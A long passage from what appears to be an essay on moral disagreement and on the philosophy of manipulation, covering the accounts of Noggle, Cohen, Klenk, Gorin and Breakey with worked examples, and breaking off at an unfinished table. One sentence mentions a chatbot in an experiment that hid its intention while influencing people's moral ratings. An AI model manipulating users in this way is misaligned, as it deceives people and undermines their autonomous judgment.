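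The post also raises a problem for its own view. Many people refuse to reconsider their beliefs because they would lose friends or their sense of who they are. The writer wonders whether this resistance is itself a kind of value. If it is, a dispute that began with a mistaken belief may become one about values.

Some apparent disagreements do disappear when we look at people's circumstances. Tersman gives the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. If conditions in those societies differ enough, both judgments could follow from the same basic principles. Within one country, values may overlap more than people expect. Most liberals and conservatives in the climate experiments by Reinero and colleagues put care and compassion first.

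Yet people can share every value and still disagree permanently if they weigh those values differently, as residents A and B did. If the congestion charge had not sped up the buses, B would have gone on opposing it without rejecting anything that A valued. The essays by Alexander and his critic give us reason to doubt that our neighbours are fanatics, but not to think that all our disputes with them would end if everyone knew the facts.

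### Would people agree if they thought long enough?

Perhaps people who now weigh things differently would agree after enough reflection. Tersman calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would continue even in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope for. Nobody has been in those conditions, so all the evidence on whether a disagreement is radical is indirect.

Richard Brandt, who had objected to Stevenson's definition of a reason, looked for such a disagreement among the Hopi people of Arizona. Hopi children often played roughly with captured birds, tying them by the leg, and few of the birds survived. The adults saw much less wrong in this than most white Americans would have. Brandt searched for a belief that could explain the difference, such as that birds feel no pain, but found none. His study, published in 1954, is one of the few to test the question directly. Michele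 Moody-Adams has criticised it, arguing that it is very hard to show that people from two cultures understand an act in the same way.

Professional philosophers may be a better test, since they know one another's arguments and have had years to think about them, and they still disagree. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third of philosophers favoured each of the three main theories of right action: consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (based on duties) and virtue ethics (based on good character). Parfit thought it was too early to draw conclusions from such disagreement, because people had been doing moral philosophy without religious constraints for only a short time. He later argued that the best versions of several rival theories agree about which acts are wrong, but many defenders of those theories were unconvinced.

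Some theorems show that people who keep sharing evidence will come to agree about the facts, provided they interpret the evidence in similar ways. Otherwise, the same evidence can move them apart. Suppose two people each think there is a 50 percent chance that a new policing scheme reduces crime, and the government then announces that it does. One thinks there is an 80 percent chance the government would say this if it were true and a 20 percent chance if it were false, so she should now be 80 percent confident in the scheme. The other thinks ministers mainly claim success for schemes that have failed, so he reverses the two figures and should now be only 20 percent confident. Both have calculated correctly. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) argues that in such cases a persuader has to bring about agreement on the background assumptions, and reports supporting evidence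 from 3,051 debates on the Reddit forum.

The spread of a moral view is weak evidence that reflection leads to it. Almost every country has outlawed slavery, and many people came to oppose it after hearing arguments against it. But wars, economic change and pressure from powerful states also helped to end it. Similarly, a dispute may last for centuries because each side has something to gain.

Better evidence would come from following people who start with opposed values for several years. Researchers could give them the same information, let them hear the best arguments on both sides, and keep their answers private so that nobody felt pressure to conform. It would support convergence if their values moved closer together and groups in different countries moved in the same direction, and count against it if people understood one another perfectly but kept their original values. Even then,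 a believer in convergence could say that they needed more time. Until someone does such a study, confident claims in either direction go beyond the evidence.

### When argument runs out

In *Deep Disagreements*, Aikin and Talisse ask what people should do when they can't argue any further. They could stop arguing, but the disagreement may remain, and Anna and Ben still have to live under the same laws.

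The simplest option is to leave each other alone, as people with different religions often do successfully. This works best when the disputed conduct mainly affects those who choose it, but the two sides may disagree about whether it does. Ben would be glad if everyone decided for themselves whether to eat pork. Anna thinks the pigs are victims, so for her, accepting this would mean giving Ben nearly everything he wants.

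Anna and Ben could also compromise on a law that allows pig farming but bans the narrowest crates. Anna would get less protection for pigs than she wants, and Ben would pay more for bacon. They wouldn't have to agree about whether the pigs' suffering matters, though compromise is harder for people who see their position as a matter of right and wrong.

A trade can leave both sides better off by their own standards. The philosopher Toby Ord called this moral trade in a 2015 article. In an example adapted from his, Anna cares a great deal about animals and somewhat about poverty, while Ben cares a great deal about poverty and not at all about animals. Ben offers to give up meat for a year if Anna gives $500 to a charity for the poor. Both prefer the trade to carrying on as before, because Ben would gladly give up meat to get $500 to people who need it and Anna would gladly give $500 to have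 one person fewer eating meat, even though neither has persuaded the other of anything.

Such trades need trust, because Anna has to believe that Ben will not eat bacon when she isn't looking and that he wasn't about to give up meat anyway. Some people will also refuse such trades on principle. If Anna thinks that paying people not to do wrong is itself wrong, she may turn Ben down even though she believes the bargain would help the pigs.

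When people can't agree on a decision, they may still agree on how to make it, by a vote, a court or the toss of a coin. They then share the premise that the procedure is fair, or at least better than fighting, and the loser doesn't have to think the winner was right. But the agreement may not last if one side loses every time, or thinks the question matters more than the procedure. If Ben's side wins a referendum on farming, Anna may accept the result and start collecting signatures for the next one, whereas Hare's real fanatic would accept it only if he had won.

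## What makes influence manipulative

When Anna runs out of arguments with Ben, she could compromise or trade, but she could also exaggerate what happens on farms, make him feel guilty, or nag him until he gives in. Many people would call all three of these manipulation and mean it as a criticism. Philosophers agree about many examples of manipulation, but not about what those examples have in common.

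### Neither coercion nor rational persuasion

Coercion forces people to do things, usually with threats, and rational persuasion gives them reasons. Defining manipulation as all other influence would be far too broad. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the examples of smiling at a clerk to get better service and dressing smartly for a job interview. An employer learns very little about a candidate from one day's clothes. The candidate hopes they will make a good impression anyway, but hardly anyone would call this manipulative. Speakers also influence people through tone of voice. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, depending on how the speaker says it. If influencing people through tone were manipulation, nearly all speech would be manipulative.

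*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle, 2026) gives the further example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which don't seem obviously manipulative even if they tell smokers nothing new. If the wide definition were right and manipulation were always wrong, rational persuasion would be the only legitimate way to influence people.

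### Bypassing reason

A narrower definition is that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice making you buy a drink without considering whether you wanted one. A more realistic example is the way a surgeon states the risk of an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree if they hear that 90 percent of patients survive than if they hear that 10 percent die. They understand the figure but don't notice the effect of the wording.

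Cases like this have led some philosophers to define manipulation as hidden influence. Others think it is enough for the manipulator to hide the intention, as the chatbot did in Teng and colleagues' experiment on moral ratings.

People often know exactly how someone is manipulating them. A parent whose child keeps asking for a new phone knows what the child wants and how the child is trying to get it. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips can all work on people who are well aware of them.

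The definition is also hard to adjust. If bypassing reason means leaving out a person's deliberation entirely, almost no everyday manipulation qualifies, but if it means any influence that isn't an argument, the smile and the interview clothes count as manipulation again. We could treat some emotional responses as part of reasoning, but then we would need to know which appeals to emotion are acceptable, which is what we wanted the definition to settle.

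In Massimo Renzo's more careful version, manipulators use a person's reasoning to make it go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are several kinds of reasons, such as moral and self-interested ones, and that we can't assess such a view until we know which kind it refers to. Some philosophers also think a person can manipulate others using only good arguments.

### Trickery and fitting emotions

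Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposes that manipulating someone means trying to lead them astray. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from what the manipulator thinks is its ideal setting.

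Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, does this with beliefs and emotions. He leads Othello to believe that his wife is unfaithful, gets him to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence, and works on his jealousy until he kills her.

This account explains why an appeal to emotion need not be manipulative. In one of Noggle's examples, a speaker vividly describes starving children so that the listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. The speaker is trying to improve the listener's judgment. In another example, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her. Paul is manipulating Peter because Paul knows that anger doesn't fit what she did.

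An emotion can also be reasonable but irrelevant to the decision it influences. Jill, for example, is worried that her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack argue about whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the possible layoffs to make her too anxious to resist him. Her anxiety about her job is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whose family they should visit.

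Guilt works the same way. If a man has stolen from his sister, a friend who makes him feel guilty may be helping him see what he has done. If he has only refused to lend her money he can't spare, the same reproaches are a guilt trip. Cohen agrees that making people feel guilty about real wrongs is usually not manipulative, but he thinks someone can "rub it in" manipulatively even when the guilt is deserved. Suppose the friend brings up the theft at every family dinner until the man pays the money back. The man ought to feel guilty and repay his sister, but the friend's method still looks manipulative.

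Noggle judges an act by the influencer's own standards because he wants manipulation to resemble lying. People aren't lying when they say something false that they believe, and on his view they aren't manipulating when they stir up an emotion they sincerely think is fitting. So a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not a manipulator. Noggle accepts this, and adds that the racist's conduct may be worse than manipulation. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, judge the act by whether the belief or emotion is really faulty. By that standard the racist is a manipulator, but so are many well-meaning people who mislead others without knowing it.

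Cohen argues that manipulators don't always lead people astray. He imagines a beggar who follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money while the father's hand is in his pocket and his children are watching. The father believes nothing false, and giving fits his values, but the beggar has chosen a moment when the father can hardly refuse. Not everyone will agree that this is manipulation, since a charity that collects outside a restaurant does something similar.

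Cohen also thinks that some lies aren't manipulative. A man in a bad mood knows the way to the market but tells a stranger that he doesn't, because he doesn't want to talk. He gives the stranger a false belief, but he isn't trying to get the stranger to do anything for him.

### Pressure short of coercion

Trickery doesn't seem to explain why nagging or peer pressure can be manipulative. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The patient could have refused, so this isn't coercion, but it isn't rational persuasion either. On this account, manipulation is pressure that makes refusing unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to refuse.

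Iago manipulates Othello without threatening him or wearing him down. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure therefore say only that some manipulation works through pressure.

Cohen also doubts that the amount of pressure separates manipulation from coercion. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. The offer might be harder to resist, but only the threat is coercion.

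We could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that manipulators always induce a mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgment, as when a parent who knows he shouldn't buy the phone gives in for some peace.

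Cohen had objected to an earlier version of this idea with an example from Anne Barnhill. You don't want to go on a family camping trip. While you are discussing it, your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and you decide, correctly, that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Your partner seems to have manipulated you, although you made no mistake.

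### Carelessness about reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk focuses on manipulators' failure to choose a method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. They may not want anyone to reason badly or feel the wrong thing, but they don't care whether their method helps the other person see reasons to do what the manipulator wants.

Klenk's account works well for the case of a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants the pupils to eat better and isn't trying to make them reason badly, but he has chosen a method that works whether or not they see any reason to choose healthy food. Klenk regards this as manipulation, though people disagree about whether it is. The account also applies to a husband who says, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." He has given his wife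 a reason to eat, but he chose the threat because it would work.

It also allows for manipulation that nobody consciously intends. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her little attention. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them, although she would sincerely deny that this was her aim.

The interview clothes are again the main difficulty for Klenk's account. The candidate chose a suit to make a good impression, without asking whether it would show the employer a reason to hire anyone. Cohen makes a similar objection to a related view of Moti Gorin's, pointing out that patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder isn't manipulative, even though it doesn't offer her a reason to cheer up. Klenk could reply that carelessness matters only when people owe each other reasons, but he would then have to say when they do.

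### Doubts about any definition

Cohen concludes from failures like these that manipulation probably has no definition. His book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025) treats it as a cluster concept. We recognise manipulation by several features, such as exploiting a person's weaknesses, hiding what one is doing, and getting inside the person's head. An act is more clearly manipulative when it has more of these features, or has them to a greater degree, but none of them is necessary. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites the cluster.

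This fits the variety of the examples better than any single definition does. But it leaves some cases without a definite answer, and two people who disagree about the beggar may both be using the word correctly. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies introduce a debate between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*.

Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we can leave the matter unsettled and ask which feature of an act makes people call it manipulative, and whether that feature is objectionable.

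### A daughter, her father and Sunday lunch

Ruth wants her father to stop eating meat. Over several weeks she tries five things:

- She tells him that some farms keep sows in crates too narrow to turn around in.
- She reminds him how much he loves animals.
- She points out that he would report a neighbour who kept a dog that way, but buys pork from farms that do it to pigs.
- She shows him a film shot inside one of these farms.
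- She tells him that if he serves meat on Sunday, she will sulk all through lunch.

The table shows when each act counts as manipulation on the four accounts.

| What Ruth does | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the fact | No | If she thinks it is false or irrelevant | No | If she would have cited anything that worked |
| Appeals to his love of animals | If every appeal to feeling bypasses reason | If she thinks the feeling is out of place | No | If she chose it only because it moves him |
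| Points out the inconsistency | No | If she thinks the two cases really differ | If she relies on shaming him | If she only wants to corner him |
| Shows the film | If every appeal to feeling bypasses reason | If she thinks it is misleading | If he isn't free to stop watching | If she chose it only for its impact |
| Threatens to sulk | Not if he knows what she is doing | If she thinks her mood shouldn't count for so much | Yes | Yes |

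The accounts agree most about the fact, though Ruth's motives can still determine whether she is tricking him or being careless. Suppose she takes the most shocking claim from a leaflet. She believes it, but she cares only whether it will upset him. She isn't trying to give him a false belief, so she isn't tricking him, but Klenk would probably say she is manipulating him.

Ruth's appeal to his love of animals is harmless if she thinks that love gives him a reason to care about pigs. But suppose she gets him talking about a dog that died last year, knowing he agrees to almost anything when he is grieving. His grief is a fitting response to the dog's death, but she is using it the way Jack used Jill's anxiety.

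The inconsistency argument could become manipulative if Ruth made it in front of guests. If her father gave up pork out of embarrassment, the pressure would have changed his behaviour, even though the argument was the same one she could have made in private.

Two daughters could show their fathers the same film of a farm. One thinks that the footage is typical and that horror is the right response to it. The other knows that it comes from the worst farm in the country and lets her father assume that most farms are like it. Only the second is manipulating her father, because she is tricking him. The loosest version of the bypassing account implies that both daughters are manipulating their fathers, since the film works partly through feeling, and this is a good reason to reject that version.

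If the film makes Ruth's father feel guilty, whether he deserves to depends on whether eating meat is wrong, which is what they disagree about. By Noggle's standard, they can decide whether she manipulated him without settling that question. If Ruth sincerely thinks he should feel guilty, she isn't tricking him, even if she is mistaken about meat. By an objective standard like Hanna's, they would have to settle the question first.

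The bypassing account has the most trouble with the threat to sulk, which most people would probably call the most manipulative of the five. Ruth's father knows what she is doing and can weigh a miserable lunch against a roast, so the threat doesn't bypass his reasoning. In a similar case of Noggle's, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant. On Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks to make her give his preference more weight than he knows it deserves. Ruth is doing the same if she knows that her mood is a poor reason for her father to change his diet. If she sincerely thinks that her distress should decide what he eats, she may be self-centred, but on Noggle's 1996 account she isn't manipulating him.

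The idea that manipulators induce mistakes leads to a different answer. If her father decides that a peaceful lunch really is worth more to him than a roast, he has made no mistake, so the threat has not worked in the way Noggle thinks manipulative pressure works. How sensibly he gives in makes no difference on the pressure and carelessness accounts.

The threat also doesn't change his mind about pigs, so he may serve a nut roast on Sunday and still buy a bacon sandwich the next day.

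### Whether manipulation is wrong

An act can be wrong without being manipulative. If Ruth kept sending her father honest, well-argued articles every day after he asked her to stop, she would be failing to respect his wishes but not manipulating him.

It is harder to say whether an act can be manipulative without being wrong. Few philosophers want to make manipulation wrong by definition, as murder is. They would rather identify what the manipulator did and then ask whether it was wrong.

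The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Hardly anyone thinks he should let the bomb explode instead. One explanation is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that something always counts against it but can be outweighed. On this view, the interrogator did the right thing, but he should have used honest means if they would have worked just as quickly. Another is that manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that we should presume it is wrong, but in some situations the presumption fails and nothing counts against it. Marcia Baron combines the two views. A footballer who fools a defender has done nothing that needs excusing, but manipulation that prevents a great harm may be justified only because it prevents that harm.

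Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, rejects even the *pro tanto* view. He argues that no feature that would make an act wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He also thinks people need manipulation as a "social lubricant", for instance to help them cooperate when reasoning with each other would be useless or make things worse. This disagreement is partly about what "manipulation" means. Cohen applies the word to calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly, but many people who think manipulation is wrong wouldn't.

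People also disagree about why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. Harm can't be the whole explanation, because people object to manipulation even when it is for their own good. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons. Manipulation fails to respect people's dignity and their right to run their own lives. It also replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about what is good for them.

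The second reason has less force against Ruth than it would if she were manipulating her father into taking up jogging. He probably knows better than she does what he enjoys eating, but he has no special knowledge of what is good for pigs. The first reason applies in both cases. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it violates some independent right, so she would ask which of the father's rights a silent lunch could violate.

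If Ruth is right about the pigs, sparing some of them might be worth one unpleasant lunch. But on the *pro tanto* view, she should still try the film first, because sulking would be unjustified if the film could persuade him.

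## Sound arguments used manipulatively

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons, because manipulators choose reasons for their effect, and a good reason may work better than a bad one. If he is right, manipulation does not always work by damaging a person's reasoning, and Ruth could manipulate her father even if she gave him only true facts and sound arguments.

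### Gorin's cases

Gorin argues against the view that a manipulator must bypass or subvert the other person's reasoning. In his first example, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones quotes Scripture while arguing for his programme, although he is very sceptical about God and Scripture. He wants voters to infer that he is like them and to treat this as a reason to vote for him.

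Jones's plan depends on the voters drawing that inference, so he hasn't bypassed their reasoning. But he has given them a false premise to reason from. The example counts against the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, and leaves open whether manipulation always leads people into a mistake.

In the second example, Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James will inherit money when Jacques dies. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. Jacques reasoned consistently from what he already believed, and James didn't exploit a bias or cloud his judgment. Gorin concludes that a manipulator can leave someone perfectly able to reason from their own beliefs and values.

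One reply is that Jacques was already making a terrible mistake in thinking that life without God isn't worth living, and that James exploited this mistake. Gorin grants that this has some force. If the purpose of reasoning is to lead people to what they really have reason to do, James made Jacques's reasoning fail. Another reply is that James did something wicked that wasn't manipulation. A lecturer who knew nothing of Jacques's other beliefs could have given him the same arguments innocently. James differs from the lecturer in wanting Jacques dead, but that doesn't necessarily make what he did manipulative.

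Gorin therefore offers two more cases, in which the listeners end up doing what they really have good reason to do:

- A man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win your trust, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and truths you can easily check. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie.
- Green is running for president only to fight global warming, but she can't win on that issue. She uses polls to find the most popular policies on everything else, argues persuasively for them and wins. She then sets about cutting emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may also be the right ones.

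Both speakers gave good reasons, and their listeners responded to them sensibly. Gorin thinks they were manipulating their listeners all the same.

Most people would probably agree, but the listeners in both cases are mistaken about the speaker. Green's voters were choosing a president as well as a set of policies, and she played down the aim that mattered most to her. The man who planned to lie seems honest but isn't. Gorin answers that you had good reason to trust him, since he never lied to you. But the man was dishonest because he was waiting for the right moment to lie, even though it never came.

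*Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) describes a version of Gorin's political example in which the politician keeps every promise. He cares only about winning office, so he argues for what voters want and delivers it to get re-elected. The voters are still wrong about his values and intentions. If he had told them, "I don't care about any of this, but I'll do it because I want the job," they might have called him cynical, but they could hardly have complained of manipulation.

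So Gorin is right that someone can manipulate a listener with a sound argument. But his political cases don't show that manipulation can happen without any mistake. An account like Noggle's can cover them if it counts trying to give someone a false belief about the speaker as manipulation.

Another of Gorin's examples is harder for such accounts to explain. A doctor words the facts about a treatment to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits the patient's own considered judgment. Depression has stopped the patient from reaching that choice by reasoning, so the doctor relies on the wording instead. Gorin calls this manipulation, though he sees nothing wrong with it. Someone who thinks the doctor is simply helping will not find it a convincing counterexample.

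### Arguing from a value one does not hold

Jones argued from a faith he didn't share, and so does anyone who uses Rawls's reasoning from conjecture. They differ in what they let the listener believe about them. Rawls says in *Public Reason Revisited* that conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative". He says speakers must explain their intentions openly and say that they do not assert the premises they argue from. They should aim to clear up what they see as a misunderstanding, and allow that it may be partly their own.

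Jones could have met these conditions by saying, "I'm not a believer, but you are. As I read your Scripture, you have a duty to look after the poor, and my programme would do that." Voters could have weighed this argument as easily as the one he gave, and the only difference is that they would not have thought he was one of them.

*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman, 2012) argues that speakers can sincerely reason from premises they don't share. An honest speaker doesn't present the premise as true, and claims only that someone who believes it has a reason to accept the conclusion. An atheist can sincerely make such a claim about God's will, just as someone who hates opera can tell an opera lover which seats to book.

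A speaker who openly argues from a premise he doesn't share must still believe that the conclusion follows from it. Suppose the secular neighbour who argued against punishing heretics has come to think that the other man's scripture, read as a whole, supports punishment. If he quotes the one gentle verse anyway, he is misleading the other man about what that scripture supports, even if he openly admits that he doesn't share the man's religion.

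Speakers can seem dishonest even when they are honest. The political philosophers Matthew Clayton and David Stevens think that politicians who answer religious opponents with religious arguments will either alienate some reasonable citizens or seem disingenuous. They would leave the task to citizens who share the opponents' faith. Wong (2019) replies in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* that politicians can avoid both problems if they are open-minded and honest about their intentions. Badano and Nuti, in *The limits of conjecture*, are more critical of conjecture as a tool of persuasion, using efforts to prevent radicalisation as their example. A young man drawn to an extreme version of his faith may well doubt that he should learn its true meaning from an official who doesn't believe in it.

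Rawls's conditions are for premises that the speaker doesn't assert, but in everyday moral reframing the speaker often believes the reason she gives. The campaigner who told B about faster buses may care more about clean air, but she also thinks faster buses are good. She doesn't have to say which reason matters most to her. She would be pretending only if she told B that free movement was her main concern, or dodged the question when B asked.

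### Willingness to use moral reframing

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose between two messages for persuading a conservative audience to be more pro-environmental, one appealing to conservative values and the other to liberal ones. Seventy-three percent chose the conservative message, saying it would be more effective. Those who rejected it said they needed to stay true to their own beliefs and values. But participants generally felt that the liberal message had more integrity, whichever one they chose. Some of those who used moral reframing therefore probably had a slightly bad conscience about it. Since the audience was imaginary, the study doesn't show how many would use such a message in a real argument.

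Liberals seem less willing to use conservative moral language when the message will go out under their own names. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes five experiments by Monica Gamez-Djokic and colleagues. In the first two, 378 and 392 participants read a local organisation's message about abortion and rated how willing they would be to share it on social media. Liberals were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights if it spoke of the sanctity of the family, social order and spiritual purity than if it spoke of autonomy and harm. Conservatives were about equally willing to share an anti-abortion message in either style.

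Two larger experiments, with 1,468 and 922 participants, found the same difference for messages about immigration. Some evidence suggested that liberals were slightly more reluctant when thousands of people could see their endorsement than when it was private. In the last experiment, with 389 participants, liberals thought that sharing messages about loyalty, authority or purity would spread conservative values, and this belief was correlated with less willingness to share them. The correlation doesn't establish why they were reluctant. Most of the decisions were also hypothetical, and the samples leaned liberal.

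The two sets of results are consistent if people mind pretending more than they mind adapting an argument. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's participants were choosing words for conservatives, whereas someone who shares a post is speaking to their own friends, who will probably assume that person believes what it says. Sharing a post about spiritual purity without believing in it would probably mislead them. Conservatives may have been less sensitive to the wording because they tend to endorse both kinds of value, so neither message would have required them to pretend.

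### Leaving out true facts

A speaker can be entirely open about their values and still be selective with the facts. Suppose Ruth knows that the narrow crates stop sows from crushing some of their piglets. She doesn't think this justifies the crates, but she expects her father would, so she never mentions it.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation. It has five conditions:

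1. The speaker wants to persuade the listener of something.
2. The speaker believes it is true and rationally justifiable.
3. The speaker knows a true fact, or an argument, that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. The speaker deliberately leaves this out for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Many omissions don't meet these conditions. A speaker with five minutes may use them for the best arguments, and nobody has to search their memory for objections or repeat what the listener already knows. But Ruth has been trying to persuade her father for weeks, so she can't use lack of time as an excuse. Mentioning the fact during a conversation about something else, where he wouldn't notice it, wouldn't excuse her either.

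Breakey thinks rational manipulation is usually wrong because it fails to respect the listener's autonomy. Persuaders normally present themselves as honest and well informed, because this makes them more convincing. Ruth's father talks to her believing that she is both, and he hasn't agreed to hear only the facts that suit her. She couldn't ask for his agreement without revealing that she was selecting the facts.

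Ruth also treats her father as someone who can't be trusted to weigh the evidence, so she weighs it for him. This leaves him with a belief he can't defend. The first farmer who tells him about the piglets may change his mind back, and he may then trust Ruth less. Ruth may also be the one who is wrong, and she loses the chance to find out from what he would have said about the piglets.

Breakey's last objection would apply even if Ruth were always right. Her father's judgment is meant to govern his own life, and a decision he bases on facts she has selected for him is less fully his own.

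Leaving out a fact because it would "mislead" raises a further problem when people's values differ. Whether the crates are justified depends partly on how much the piglets' lives matter compared with the sow's misery, and Ruth and her father may weigh these differently. He might give the fact more weight than she does without misunderstanding anything. If Ruth hid it, she would be deciding a question of value for him while telling herself that she was protecting him from an error.

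Some people argue that good results can justify such omissions. The philosopher Stephen John argues that it is sometimes acceptable for climate scientists to hide complications from the public. For example, a policymaker might ignore an estimate with all its qualifications but act on a single, falsely precise figure. Breakey accepts that an extreme emergency might justify manipulation, but thinks that good results are not normally enough to excuse it. McKenna adds a practical objection. John himself says that people who reject scientific claims often suspect scientists of making them out of self-interest. If these people find out that scientists have been hiding complications, they will have better grounds for their suspicion.

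Omission is much less troubling when listeners expect it. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, such as some of a defendant's past misconduct. Customers know that a salesperson wants to sell, and voters know that a candidate will not make the case for a rival. In an angry quarrel, neither side expects the other to help its case. These listeners can discount what they hear and look elsewhere for the rest.

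The difficult cases involve conflicting expectations. A newspaper columnist may have an obvious political slant, but fair-minded columnists discuss awkward facts. A doctor may recommend a treatment but also needs the patient's informed consent. If your best friend sells cars, you may expect the truth about a car's faults, while your friend thinks you know how salespeople talk. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is possible in all these cases, because the listener's expectations matter as well as the speaker's.

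### When it is wrong to give someone good reasons

Mitchell and Douglas argue that rational persuasion, even by their strict definition, can be *pro tanto* wrong. They list five faults that can make influence wrong, and an honest argument can have any of them: it may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead them into a mistake, treat them as less than an equal, harm them, or come from someone who has no standing to influence them.

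Mitchell and Douglas take an example from the philosopher Claudia Mills, in which a politician tailors his message to each audience. He talks about jobs in a conservative working-class district and doesn't mention his support for gay rights. He talks about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group and doesn't mention his plan to cut AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable, because no speech can cover everything and it makes sense to discuss what the audience cares about most. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he avoids AIDS research because discussing it would lose him votes, even though the gay and lesbian group may care about it as much as gay rights.

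By this standard, the campaigner for the congestion charge did nothing wrong in talking to A about shops and to B about buses. She would have done wrong if she had known that the charge would close the car park beside A's favourite shops and had mentioned this only to cyclists.

A speaker can also use true statements to produce a false belief. Daphne knows that the corner shop has closed unexpectedly, but she wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, and that none of the regular customers he has met today mentioned a closure. Each statement is true and would usually be good evidence. Mitchell and Douglas count this as rational persuasion, and it is also plainly deceptive.

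Their third kind of case involves no deception. Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to have an abortion. Alice, who hardly knows her, immediately offers strong arguments for one of the options, though Bertha hasn't asked for them and has had no time to think. The same arguments might be welcome from a close friend a week later.

Mitchell and Douglas think the internet makes such wrongs more likely, or worse when they happen. Speakers can reach huge audiences quickly and choose precisely who sees each message. In a separate article, Mitchell argues that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead people even if the speaker uses only rational persuasion. A reporter could attend both of the politician's speeches and compare them, but perhaps nobody will see two targeted advertisements side by side.

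In a published reply, *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, Marin (2024) shifts attention from the persuader to the setting. Suppose you look online for a healthier diet and find one camp recommending fat and another recommending carbohydrates. They disagree about which blood test best measures health, and both cite scientific studies. You can't judge which side has the stronger evidence, so something trivial, such as which side you read first, may decide what you eat for years. This counts as rational persuasion by Mitchell and Douglas's definition, and it could damage your health. Yet everyone may have argued honestly, in which case better conduct by persuaders would not solve the problem.

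McKenna concludes that a way of persuading someone can be impermissible even if it produces a rational change of mind. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher George Tsai, Claire is choosing between law school and graduate study in philosophy, and her father, Peter, bombards her with arguments for law. In another, Craig's doctor argues at length for a device that would help with Craig's chronic condition, though the doctor knows little about what living with the device would be like. Claire and Craig might be rational to accept these arguments. But Peter is Claire's father, and the doctor controls which treatments Craig can get, so both put pressure on a decision that isn't theirs. McKenna thinks defenders of nudging wrongly assume that a nudge is acceptable if people respond to it rationally.

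Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, objects that cases like Claire's depend on things other than giving reasons. Galley thinks persuaders go wrong when they speak with an air of authority and leave no room for the other person to argue back. Galley also warns against the opposite fault of withholding evidence. In one example, a professor meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has good evidence to show her but keeps quiet because he thinks she can't weigh it. Galley calls this paternalistic because it treats her as someone to manage rather than reason with.

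Galley's objection usefully corrects the view that reasons themselves threaten autonomy. It is weaker against McKenna's thesis, which is about whole strategies of persuasion. Peter's strategy includes when and how often he speaks, and his daughter can't separate his arguments from the fact that her father is making them.

### A disclosure test

Breakey says that rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test", because it can't work with the listener's understanding and consent. We can extend the test to all the cases above by asking whether the persuasion would still work if the listener knew the speaker's aim, real values and omissions. If it wouldn't, it is manipulative by this test.

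| Case | Would it still work? | Is the test's answer right? |
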